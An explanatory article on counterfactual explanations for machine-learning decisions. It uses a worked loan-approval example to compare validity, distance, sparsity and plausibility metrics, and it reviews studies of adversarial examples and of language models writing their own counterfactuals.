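# Metrics for counterfactual explanations and the limits of matching real data

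## What counterfactual explanations are and why their quality is hard to measure

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a model would have to differ for the model to give another, chosen output. In the standard example, a bank's software rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The altered input, here the imagined applicant earning £45,000, is the counterfactual. The explanation gives only one way in which the output depends on the input, and leaves out the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of variables.

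The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) in mind. By 2020, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues) listed more than fifty technical papers. The idea also has some legal backing. A phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet, and in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the firm had to tell the customer. The court held that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, and that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed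 the result.

### A small loan model

Suppose a bank records four things about each applicant: age, income, debt and years in the current job, with money in thousands. Its model computes

income − 0.5 × debt + 2 × years in job

and approves the loan if the result is at least 30. Age is on file but plays no part in the formula. The applicant is 19, earns 28, owes 12 and has spent 1 year in the job. That gives 28 − 6 + 2 = 24, six points short, and the bank refuses the loan.

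### The search problem

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed constant. The statement describes only the model, so it can be true even if the model is wrong about the world, and people can make it without knowing what causes what in the world.

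To find the new values, they turned the training of a model around. In training, the data stay fixed and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

In this expression, x is the original input, x′ is the candidate, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when f(x′) equals y′. The other term, d, is a distance between the candidate and the original, so every change adds to the total. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

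The loan model shows how λ works. If only income varies, the distance is the rise in income t, and the target score is 30, then the total is λ(t − 6)² + t, which is smallest at t = 6 − 1/(2λ). With λ at 0.1 the best rise is 1, which leaves the applicant on 25 points. With λ at 1 it is 5.5, and with λ at 10 it is 5.95. The procedure is therefore to solve, raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. In this example, the score stays below the threshold at any finite λ, so the bank would still refuse. Someone has to run the model on the result to check whether it reaches the threshold.

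With a more complicated model, the optimiser can also stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternatives.

### Validity, and four valid answers

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the chosen output for it. Validity has the most clear-cut test of any property in this field, since anyone with access to the model can run the counterfactual through it and check the output. According to the online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, most authors report the share of generated counterfactuals that pass. Some accept any output that differs from the original, while others require a particular one (for a yes-or-no loan decision, the two criteria are equivalent).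 More detailed versions of the metric record the model's confidence in the target class.

Four candidates for the refused applicant all pass:

| Case | Age | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 19 | 28 | 12 | 1 | 24 |
| A | 19 | 34 | 12 | 1 | 30 |
| B | 19 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 23 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 31 |
| D | 19 | 28 | 12 | 4 | 30 |

A, earning 6,000 more, is easy to state and understand, but whether it works depends on how the applicant gets the money. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, the years in the job drop to zero and the score is 34 − 6 + 0 = 28, so the application is refused again. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) illustrates almost the same case, with a model that uses income and length of employment. In its figure, the applicant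 who changes jobs stays on the wrong side of the line, while the one who waits for a raise crosses it with a smaller increase than the one in the explanation. Likewise, after another year in the job, the applicant here needs a raise of only 4,000, because 32 − 6 + 4 = 30.

B also changes a single feature, and paying off a debt is at least a concrete action. But the applicant would have to clear the entire 12,000 on an income of 28,000, because a remaining debt of even 1,000 would leave the score at 29.5.

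The bank copied C from its own files, so we know that a real person was 23, earned 32, owed 6 and had a year in the job. The other candidates don't offer that reassurance. Researchers call a counterfactual that is itself a record *native*. But C differs from the applicant in three features, including age, which has no effect on the decision. An applicant who read the differences as reasons would wrongly conclude that their youth had counted against them.

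D changes one number, and each of its numbers is ordinary on its own. Together, they describe a 19-year-old who has held the same job since about 15. The applicant cannot become that person, because three more years in the job would make them 22. The advice implied by D is still sound: at 22, with four years in the job and nothing else different, the applicant would score 30. The model has no term for age, so it gives this 22-year-old the same score as the 19-year-old in D.

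### Why there is no answer key

Any mix of changes that makes up six points is valid, such as earning 2 more, repaying 4 and staying another year. For a complex model, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, estimate that a single decision may have thousands of counterfactuals or more. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, point out that every counterfactual is "correct" in the sense that it changes the model's decision, but is not guaranteed to be useful.

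Other kinds of explanations also lack a correct answer to compare against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and attributes part of the problem to missing ground truth, since judging an explanation right or wrong would require knowing how the model reasons internally. That account seems incomplete for counterfactuals. We can read the whole loan model, which is one line long, and still not know whether A is a better answer than B.

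In practice, different algorithms give very different counterfactuals. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows this with the results of ten algorithms for one person in a well-known Australian credit dataset. Brughmans and colleagues compared 12 methods, ten of them counterfactual, across 40 datasets and two models, producing over 192,000 explanations. The methods disagreed so much that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from could include or leave out a feature at will.

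This freedom can be abused. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan and has five valid counterfactuals. The one that changes the fewest features raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender to male. The nearest one by straight-line distance on rescaled features leaves her gender alone and changes her income, contract type and age. Fewest changes and shortest distance are both standard rules for choosing the best counterfactual, so a lender with something to hide could look at the candidates, pick the convenient one and then announce the rule that selects it.

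*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) covers nine desirable properties of explanation methods and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible to satisfy together, so no method can have all nine. One such combination requires a method to always return a non-empty answer, give the same answer to everyone who got the same decision, and name only values that the person does not already have. In the loan model, "an income of 34" names a value the 19-year-old does not have. But the bank also refuses someone who earns 34, owes 20 and has a year in the job (34 − 10 + 2 = 26), and that person would have to get the same answer despite already having the income. The paper also shows which combinations are compatible, but somebody still has to choose which properties to require.

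Which counterfactual to give depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues named three purposes, which are to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what to change for a better result next time. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that these purposes can require different explanations, and they give a persuasive example. A bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. "Had you been five to ten years younger" explains the refusal, but the applicant can't act on it. The applicant could work towards owing $50,000 less and earning $20,000 more, but an explanation that mentions only those changes conceals the main reason for the refusal.

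Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting from recourse by what the person wants to change. Someone who contests wants to change a past decision, whereas recourse is the ability to get a better result from a later one. Suppose that the 19-year-old has no debt and the bank typed in 12 by mistake. B is then the right explanation to give them, since it exposes the error that led the bank to refuse the loan. A would send them to look for more money. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about using counterfactuals to find such errors. The example suggests why, since the applicant learns of the mistake only if the one explanation they receive happens to mention debt.

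### The dataset, the distribution, the world and the person

Wachter and colleagues found in their experiments that closeness to the original input is not enough. They trained a small network to predict law students' grades from data in which race took only the values 0 and 1, but their search for counterfactuals returned students with a race of 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. With images, the same kind of search produces pictures that look unchanged to a person but get a different label, apparently because they lie just outside the range of real images. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input.

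Realism requires that the case a counterfactual describes could occur in the world. No program can check that directly, so researchers compute a plausibility score, which is any number that stands in for realism and is computed from data or a model of the data. Much of the confusion in this literature arises because "plausible" can refer to any of four things.

The dataset is a finite list of records. A counterfactual has dataset membership if it is identical to one of them on every feature, as C is. The distribution is the process that produced the records and would produce new ones if the bank kept collecting them. A counterfactual has data support if it lies where that process puts appreciable probability. It is possible if a person with those features could exist, whether or not such people apply to this bank. It is reachable for a particular person if they could get from their present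 state to the one it describes.

None of these can replace another. A 19-year-old like A may be common among the bank's applicants and still be missing from its files, because a few thousand records cannot cover every combination of four numbers. A case can also be real but rare in the distribution. Asemota and Hooker (2024) point out in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* that if ethnicity is among the features, the data will be densest around the majority, so a rule that favours dense regions may give minorities worse explanations. Even a realistic counterfactual may be impossible for a particular person to act on. Karimi and colleagues describe a Middle Eastern PhD student who is refused a US visa. Students with the same record and another birthplace do get visas, so the counterfactual is entirely realistic, but the student cannot change where they were born.

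Published definitions vary in how carefully they distinguish these four. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) asks for high likelihood under the distribution that generated the dataset, which at least makes clear which one it means. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses reconstruction error, roughly how badly a model of the data rebuilds the candidate, and takes a low error to show that counterfactuals fit the training distribution and "are more realistic". That requires two inferences, one from a model of the data to the distribution and another from the distribution to the world. Even Karimi and colleagues, who carefully separate what is plausible from what a person can do, illustrate an implausible state with both low probability and absence from the dataset, as if the two were much the same.

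*Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) uses a cruder stand-in but is more cautious about part of it. Its experiments keep each feature between the lowest and highest values in the data. They also rule out changes to features such as age, but the paper warns that for some datasets these restrictions only limit the explanation and are not claims about real-world recourse. The range limits need a similar warning. If ages in the bank's records run from 18 to 70 and years in the job from 0 to 40, the limits allow a 19-year-old with thirty years' service, and D passes this check.

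Of the four, reachability has the least to do with anything in the bank's files. *FACE* (2019), named after the algorithm it introduces, treats the lack of a feasible path from a person's present state to the suggested one as a separate flaw, as when a low-skilled mortgage applicant is told to double their salary. Asemota and Hooker argue that closeness to data can help verify only that a counterfactual could be some observed person, whereas advice has to describe someone this applicant could become. C, for example, is a possible but slow future for the 19-year-old, who would have to change jobs at about 22, earn more and halve the debt. For a refused applicant of 40, the same record is just as real and just as exact a match, but they can never reach it.

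## Measuring how small the change is

The most common scores compare the counterfactual only with the original input. Proximity measures the distance between the two, and sparsity counts the features that differ.

Candidate C shows why a small change is worth having. It would still reach the threshold if we put the age back to 19 and lowered the income to 31. This would cut the total change from 14 to 9 and remove the misleading difference in age.

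### The formulas and what they assume

Write $x_k$ for the original value of feature k, $x'_k$ for its value in the counterfactual, and p for the number of features. Sparsity is a count:

$$\text{features changed}=\sum_k \mathbb{1}[x_k\neq x'_k]$$

Proximity has many versions, and these four are among the most common:

$$L_1=\sum_k|x_k-x'_k| \qquad\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_k(x_k-x'_k)^2}$$

$$L_1/\text{MAD}=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k} \qquad\qquad \text{Gower}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\max_k-\min_k}$$

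Despite the name, a lower proximity score means a closer counterfactual.

Every changed feature adds one to the count, whether the change is a raise of £1 or £1 million. The count also depends on how the bank has laid out its columns. If the bank recorded card debt and car loans separately, and the applicant had both, B would change two features instead of one.

L1 counts one unit of any feature the same as one unit of any other. In the loan example, £1,000 of income counts the same as a year of age or a year in the job. L2, the straight-line distance, also treats units as equal, but it squares the differences, so one large change produces a larger distance than several small ones with the same total.

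The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median distance between the incomes in the records and the median income. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count as smaller if people in the data differ widely on that feature. Wachter and colleagues suggested this version as a sensible first choice, partly because a few extreme records barely affect the MAD. The division can't be done if more than half of the records share a value, since the MAD is then zero.

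Gower distance divides the difference in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results, which gives a number between 0 and 1. It assumes that crossing the full range of one feature is as big a change as crossing the full range of another.

Features without a numerical scale, such as a neighbourhood, need a separate rule. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and adds the number of changed categories to the L1/MAD distance for the numerical features. Changing the neighbourhood then adds as much to the total distance as changing the floor space by one MAD, which is an arbitrary equivalence.

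To score the four candidates, suppose that in the bank's records age has a MAD of 8 and a range of 52, income has 10 and 100, debt has 6 and 60, and years in the job has 2 and 40.

| Measure | A (income +6) | B (debt −12) | C (real record) | D (years +3) | Nearest first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features changed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | A, B and D tie |
| L1 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 3 | D, A, B, C |
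| L2 | 6 | 12 | 8.2 | 3 | D, A, C, B |
| L1/MAD | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | A, D, C, B |
| Gower | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.019 | A, D, B, C |

The four distances rank the counterfactuals in four different orders. Rescaling moves D out of first place, and the order of B and C depends on the formula. Under L1/MAD, C is slightly nearer than B, even though C changes three features and B changes only one. A low L1 score therefore does not guarantee a sparse counterfactual.

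Minimising L1 tends to produce sparse answers, and the loan model shows why. Gaining the six missing points requires an L1 change of 6 through income alone, 12 through debt alone and 3 through years in the job alone. The change for a mix is a weighted average of these figures (two points from each source gives 2 + 4 + 1 = 7), so no mix can be smaller than the smallest single-feature change. Under L2, the nearest approved point adds 1.14 to income, takes 0.57 off the debt and adds 2.29 years in the job, at a distance of 2.62. It is nearer than D, but an applicant would have to change all three features by awkward amounts.

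### Units and other people's records

Under plain L1, changing the units can change the ranking even when the applicant and the model stay the same. If the bank records time in the job in months, D's change becomes 36 and D drops from first place to last. If the bank records money in pounds instead of thousands, B's distance is 12,000 and C's is 10,004, so C overtakes B.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a law student who had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. They searched for the nearest student with an average predicted grade, using the unscaled squared L2 distance and restricting race to its two permitted values. The search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, because grade points span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a large change in them added little to the distance. When they scaled each feature by its standard deviation,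 the search returned a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With L1/MAD, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

Their standard-deviation formula divides a squared difference by the standard deviation, but it would have to divide by the variance to cancel the units. Recording income in pounds rather than thousands of pounds would therefore still multiply the income term by 1,000.

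Dividing by the MAD or the range cancels the units, but the weight of each feature relative to the others then depends on the bank's other customers. At the bank above, the MADs are 2 years for time in the job and £10,000 for income, so a year in the job counts for as much as £5,000 of income. At a second bank with the same model but an MAD of 6 years for time in the job, a year counts for only about £1,700. There, D scores 0.5 and A scores 0.6, so D is the nearest again, and the same applicant gets different advice. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and $10,000 when scaled by another's. They call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view.

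Gower distance is particularly sensitive to extreme records. One unrelated customer earning just over £1 million would increase the range of incomes from 100 to 1,000, reducing C's distance from 0.054 to 0.045, below B's 0.050.

There is some evidence that this matters less in benchmarks. *NICE* (2021), which introduces an algorithm of that name, ranks several algorithms under L1 and L2, each with two kinds of scaling. The four rankings all correlate with each other above 0.9, and somewhat less with the ranking by sparsity. But two algorithms each did significantly better on the version of L1 that it was built to minimise. The ranking of algorithms over many cases can also stay stable while the one answer that a refused applicant sees changes with the measure.

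Barocas and colleagues suggest basing the scale on how much money, effort or time a change would really take. That would be the right measure for recourse, but not for someone who wants to know the main reason for the refusal. It also differs from person to person, and a lender would have to know a great deal about the applicant to estimate it.

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the chosen distance may also differ from the similarity that the model uses internally. The loan model ignores age, yet every distance in the table counts C's four-year change in age.

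### Features that move together

D is the nearest candidate under both unscaled distances, even though the applicant would have had to start the job at about age 15. The formulas can't account for this because they score each feature separately and add up the results. Three more years in the job increase the distance by the same amount whether the applicant is 19 or 50.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they treated features as independent. They defended this by noting that counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data, and errors often are independent. If a clerk mistypes the years in the job, the age on file is still correct. Under a suitable model of such errors, the counterfactual with the lowest weighted L1 distance is also the most likely set of mistakes that would account for the refusal. They added that an accurate causal model would be hard to build and harder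 to explain to the public. The argument about errors is a good reason to use L1 to check a file, but it doesn't support using L1 for advice, because an applicant who spends three more years in the job also gets three years older.

Mahalanobis distance is the standard correction. *FOCUS* (2019), a paper on counterfactuals for models built from many decision trees, gives it as

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}C^{-1}(x-x')}$$

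where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together. Suppose that age has a standard deviation of 12 years and time in the job one of 6, that the correlation between them is 0.6, and that neither is correlated with income or debt. Compare D with the applicant's own future at 22, with four years in the job. If we ignore the correlation, D is 0.50 away and the future applicant 0.56. With the correlation included, D moves out to 0.63 and the future applicant comes in to 0.50. The order is now the sensible one, even though the future applicant differs in two features and D in one.

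But 0.63 is still a short distance. A correlation describes how age and time in the job go together on average, whereas the problem with D comes from a limit on how early people start work. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*. They derive a distance by treating the original and the counterfactual as a pair drawn together from the data distribution, which lets them express subtler dependencies.

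Asael and colleagues use explicit rules, such as one that nobody under 17 holds a doctorate. They applied such rules to the output of DiCE, a well-known method that looks for several counterfactuals that are close to the original but different from one another. Across four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. A counterfactual that breaks a rule is not necessarily impossible. One of the paper's illustrative rules rejects a one-bedroom flat of 1,750 square feet because a two-bedroom flat in the sample has only 1,400, but large one-bedroom flats do exist. Still, the figures are high enough to show that D is not an isolated case. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, tested four algorithms on five datasets and concluded that proximity or sparsity alone is a poor indicator of quality (a later section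 covers the conflict with plausibility).

### The nearest counterfactual and the adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known case, an image classifier labels a turtle figurine as a rifle. Attackers look for a small change that alters the output, and researchers look for counterfactuals the same way. Wachter and colleagues noticed this at the outset and called the smallest such change to an image "a counterfactual by a different name".

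In the loan model, the two searches can end at the same point. DeepFool, a standard attack, moves the input in the direction that raises the score fastest. The weights on income, debt and years in the job are 1, −0.5 and 2, and their squares sum to 5.25. To gain six points, DeepFool multiplies each weight by 6/5.25, which changes the three inputs by 1.14, −0.57 and 2.29. These are also the changes that minimise L2.

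*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) showed that, for models that are approximately linear near the input, Wachter's search and two standard attacks, including DeepFool, give the same answer under certain settings. The paper also tested, on real data about income and criminal justice, whether counterfactual methods and attacks ranked the features in the same order by how they had changed them. For methods of the same family, the average rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00. The experiments used L2 and allowed every feature to change, which favours a match. A search that minimised L1 and held age fixed would probably look less like an attack.

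Researchers disagree about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) treats the two as formally equivalent and locates the difference in the features, since people can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in a thousand pixels. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) objects that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would still have counterfactuals, because for any 3 there is a nearest image that it labels 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. This distinction seems right to me as a matter of definition, but a proximity score can't capture it, because the distance is the same whether or not the model's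 answer is a mistake.

The applicant who falsely writes "4" for years in the job and an honest applicant who has worked there for four years both submit the same numbers as D. Both are 3 away from the original.

Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worst with images. An image has so many pixels that the training data cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output there is unreliable. Tables with a few meaningful columns are safer, in his view partly because distances that favour few changes often preserve the relations between features. D is a counterexample, because changing only one of two linked features breaks the link.

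### Counterfactuals that language models write for themselves

Measuring how far a counterfactual overshoots requires knowing the nearest valid one, but most models have too many possible inputs to search them all. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a set of possible inputs small enough to list in full. They studied large language models, which can make a prediction and then write their own counterfactual for it.

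The researchers built three datasets, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. In one, the model predicts from age and education whether a person earns over $50,000 (1,920 combinations). The others concern house prices (1,600) and heart disease (1,936). The researchers collected the model's prediction for every combination, which gave them its complete decision boundary. Then, for each case, they asked the model to revise the input so that its prediction would change, and checked the result against the predictions they had collected. Excess distance is the Gower distance from the original input to the model's counterfactual, minus the distance to the nearest valid one, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the full span of the dataset.

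They used two prompts. The unconstrained prompt asked only for a revision that would change the answer. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest such revision and explained Gower distance. These are the averages over seven models:

| Dataset | Valid, unconstrained | Excess distance | Valid, minimal | Excess distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
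| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

Without the request for a small change, the models nearly always crossed the boundary, but often by a long way. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an answer is valid but reveals almost nothing about where the model's boundary is. When the prompt asked for a minimal change, most revisions stopped short of the boundary. The highest validity was 67%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income.

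The low excess distances under the minimal prompt need careful interpretation because the average excludes edits that fail to produce a valid counterfactual. Tiny edits succeed mainly when the original input was already near the boundary.

In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four houses by Gower distance every time, so poor arithmetic does not account for the results. An unstable decision boundary does not account for them either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. They also read 30 of a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces and found no attempt to predict its own answers. Telling the model to predict them raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

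The models are now old. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024, and the other five, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, date from January to April 2025. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer study, but it is not a replication, and the ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models it tested are no more recent. Its tasks used film reviews and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas Mayne and colleagues had seen no clear link with general ability. But Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness by the amount of text changed and did not know the true minimum, so an edit could be small and still be larger than necessary. One of their prompts had the model identify the key evidence first, and it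 produced smaller edits and lower validity, much as the minimal prompt did.

Mayne and colleagues also report an "exact match" score, which is the share of cases in which the model finds a nearest valid counterfactual. It averaged 2.9% with the unconstrained prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. Unlike the exact-match rate defined by dataset membership, this score does not involve matching a real person's record, because the researchers generated the records themselves and included every permitted answer. In the loan example under plain L1, D would count as an exact match in their sense even if the bank had never had such a customer, while C, the real record, would not.

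## Scoring closeness to the data

D scores well on proximity even though the applicant would have had to start the job at about 15. Comparing D with the applicant alone doesn't reveal this problem, so plausibility scores use other people's records. DFKI's catalogue divides these scores into distances to the training data and statistical tests of whether the counterfactual is an outlier. At best, they estimate how well the data support a counterfactual, not how realistic it is.

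### Distance to the records

The simplest score is the distance from the counterfactual x′ to the nearest record in the target class. If T is the set of records in that class (for the bank, its approved applicants), then

$$\text{nearest}(x')=\min_{a\in T} d(x',a)$$

This score measures how far a counterfactual is from the records, using a distance such as L1 or Gower. A counterfactual identical to a record scores zero, and a larger score suggests a less plausible case.

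Some versions in the catalogue search the whole training set instead of only the target class. If the refused applicant's own record is in the training set, every small edit to it is close to a real record, the original, so even an adversarial example would get an excellent score.

Restricting the search to approved records closes the loophole, but D still scores well. Suppose the approved records nearest to our candidates are C and a 22-year-old who has the applicant's income and debt and four years in the job. Under L1, D is 3 away from the 22-year-old, because they differ only in age, while A is 12 away from either record. Dividing by the MADs gives 0.4 for D and 1.7 for A. D therefore scores as more plausible than A, even though A is an ordinary young worker who happens not to be in the bank's records. The usual distances don't capture what is wrong with D, so a score based on them doesn't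 either.

A single bad record can also spoil the score. If a clerk once typed 40 years in the job for a 19-year-old, a counterfactual that repeats the mistake scores zero. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, wanted to avoid this risk, so they averaged the distance over a sample S of target-class records:

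$$\text{mean}(x')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S} d(x',a)$$

They call the result implausibility and use L2 by default. One bad record now has little influence, but the average has a serious flaw. For example, a target class might have one feature and two groups of records, at 0 and 10, with none in between.

| Score | At 0 | At 5 (empty) | At 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest record | 0 | 5 | 0 |
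| Mean distance, equal groups | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean distance, 90% of records at 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Mean over closest 10%, equal groups | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean over closest 10%, 95% of records at 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When the records are split equally between two clusters 10 apart, the mean distance to the records is 5 from either cluster and also 5 from the empty midpoint. The nearest-record distance is 0 at either cluster and 5 at the midpoint, so it does distinguish the gap from the data. With more features, the mean can even be lower in the gap than at the clusters. For three equal groups, each 10 from the others, the mean L2 distance is 6.7 at each group and 5.8 at the empty point in the middle.

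In the third row of the table, a real person in the minority, at 10, scores 9, which is worse than the score at the midpoint, where there is nobody. This is an example of Asemota and Hooker's worry about rules that favour dense regions.

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) averages the distance to only the closest 10% of the target class. This works when the class has two equal groups, and it dilutes the effect of a single typing error. It fails for any group much smaller than 10% of the class, because the average then has to include people from outside the group.

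### Distance relative to the neighbours

A gap of £5,000 between a counterfactual and the nearest approved income means little unless we know how tightly the approved incomes are packed. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, therefore proposed a relative distance. Let a₀ be the record nearest to the counterfactual among those that the model correctly puts in the target class, and let a₁ be the nearest other such record to a₀. Then

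$$P(x')=\frac{d(x',a_0)}{d(a_0,a_1)}$$

A counterfactual £5,000 from a₀ has P = 5 if a₀ and a₁ are £1,000 apart, and P = 0.5 if they are £10,000 apart. A plausible counterfactual should be about as far from its neighbour as that neighbour is from the rest of the data.

Laugel and colleagues illustrated the criterion on a two-feature version of the iris dataset of flower measurements. For one flower, a method that looks for the closest counterfactual gave P = 0.82. HCLS, which looks for the point with the highest probability of the other class within a maximum distance, gave P = 12.98. Over the whole test set, 86.7% of HCLS's counterfactuals had a P between 0 and 3, but some reached about 14.

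P depends on just two records, and if a₀ has an exact duplicate it requires dividing by zero. The local outlier factor (LOF), a standard tool for finding outliers, uses k neighbours instead. Write r_k(a) for the distance from record a to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(x) for the k records nearest to x. The local density at x is

$$\rho_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a\in N_k(x)}\max\{d(x,a),\,r_k(a)\}\right]^{-1}$$

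and LOF compares the density around the neighbours with the density around the counterfactual:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a\in N_k(x')}\frac{\rho_k(a)}{\rho_k(x')}$$

A value near 1 means that the area around the counterfactual is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. A value far above 1 indicates an outlier. Laugel and colleagues equate P with LOF at k = 1. This is nearly right, but the maximum in the density formula stops LOF from falling below 1 at k = 1, so the 0.82 would become 1.

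Using more neighbours doesn't fully solve the problem of duplicates. If a record has k exact copies, its neighbours are at distance zero and its density is infinite, or enormous if the software adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. This may have happened in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024). On two of the paper's seven datasets, the counterfactuals from its own method had average LOFs of about 42 million and 65 million. For a different classifier on the second of these datasets, the average was 1.08. A few extreme cases can produce such a difference, so the median would be more informative than the mean.

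Readers also have to check whether a high published LOF is good or bad. Wielopolski and colleagues report the raw factor, for which large values are bad. Bilkhoo and colleagues score an ordinary point as +1 and an outlier as −1, so large values are good, and an average of 0.5 means that a quarter of the counterfactuals were outliers.

Isolation Forest, another common outlier detector, splits the data with random cuts and treats a point as anomalous if it takes only a few cuts to separate it from the rest.

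### Near a record or connected to one

Laugel and colleagues also wanted counterfactuals to be connected to the data. A counterfactual is connected if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified record of the target class, and the model gives the same output all the way along. In practice, a program looks for a chain of points

$$e_0=x',\ e_1,\ \ldots,\ e_N=a \qquad\text{with}\qquad d(e_i,e_{i+1})<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(e_i)=f(x')$$

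where a is the record and ε is a small step length. The score is 1 if such a chain exists and 0 if it doesn't.

Being connected to a record is different from being near one. For example, a faulty model that looks only at income might approve incomes of 30 or more and also those between 28.5 and 29. The bank's approved customers earn from 30 to 100. A counterfactual of 28.9 is only 1.1 from the nearest customer, but it is not connected to any of them because the model rejects incomes between 29 and 30. A counterfactual of 300 is 200 from the nearest customer but is connected, because the model approves every income in between. The result also depends on the step length. With ε = 2, a chain could jump from 28.9 to 30 and miss the gap.

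The argument for connectedness is that an explanation should rest on something the model learned from data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues give the example of a physician, for whom an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless or even dangerous. This argument is good when the explanation serves as advice, but weaker when someone is looking for faults. The faulty model does approve an income of 28.9, so the counterfactual is faithful to the model, and an auditor would want to see it.

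The same paper measured how often the problem can arise. The researchers sampled points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified record of another class. They then checked whether the points that the classifier assigned to that other class were connected to any training record. Across five combinations of dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of test cases had unconnected points nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending.

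Actual methods did better than these risk figures might suggest. The researchers ran three methods on the difficult cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby candidates were unconnected. The worst result was on the iris data, where 63% of the counterfactuals were connected. On the housing and reoffending data, the lowest figure was 84%.

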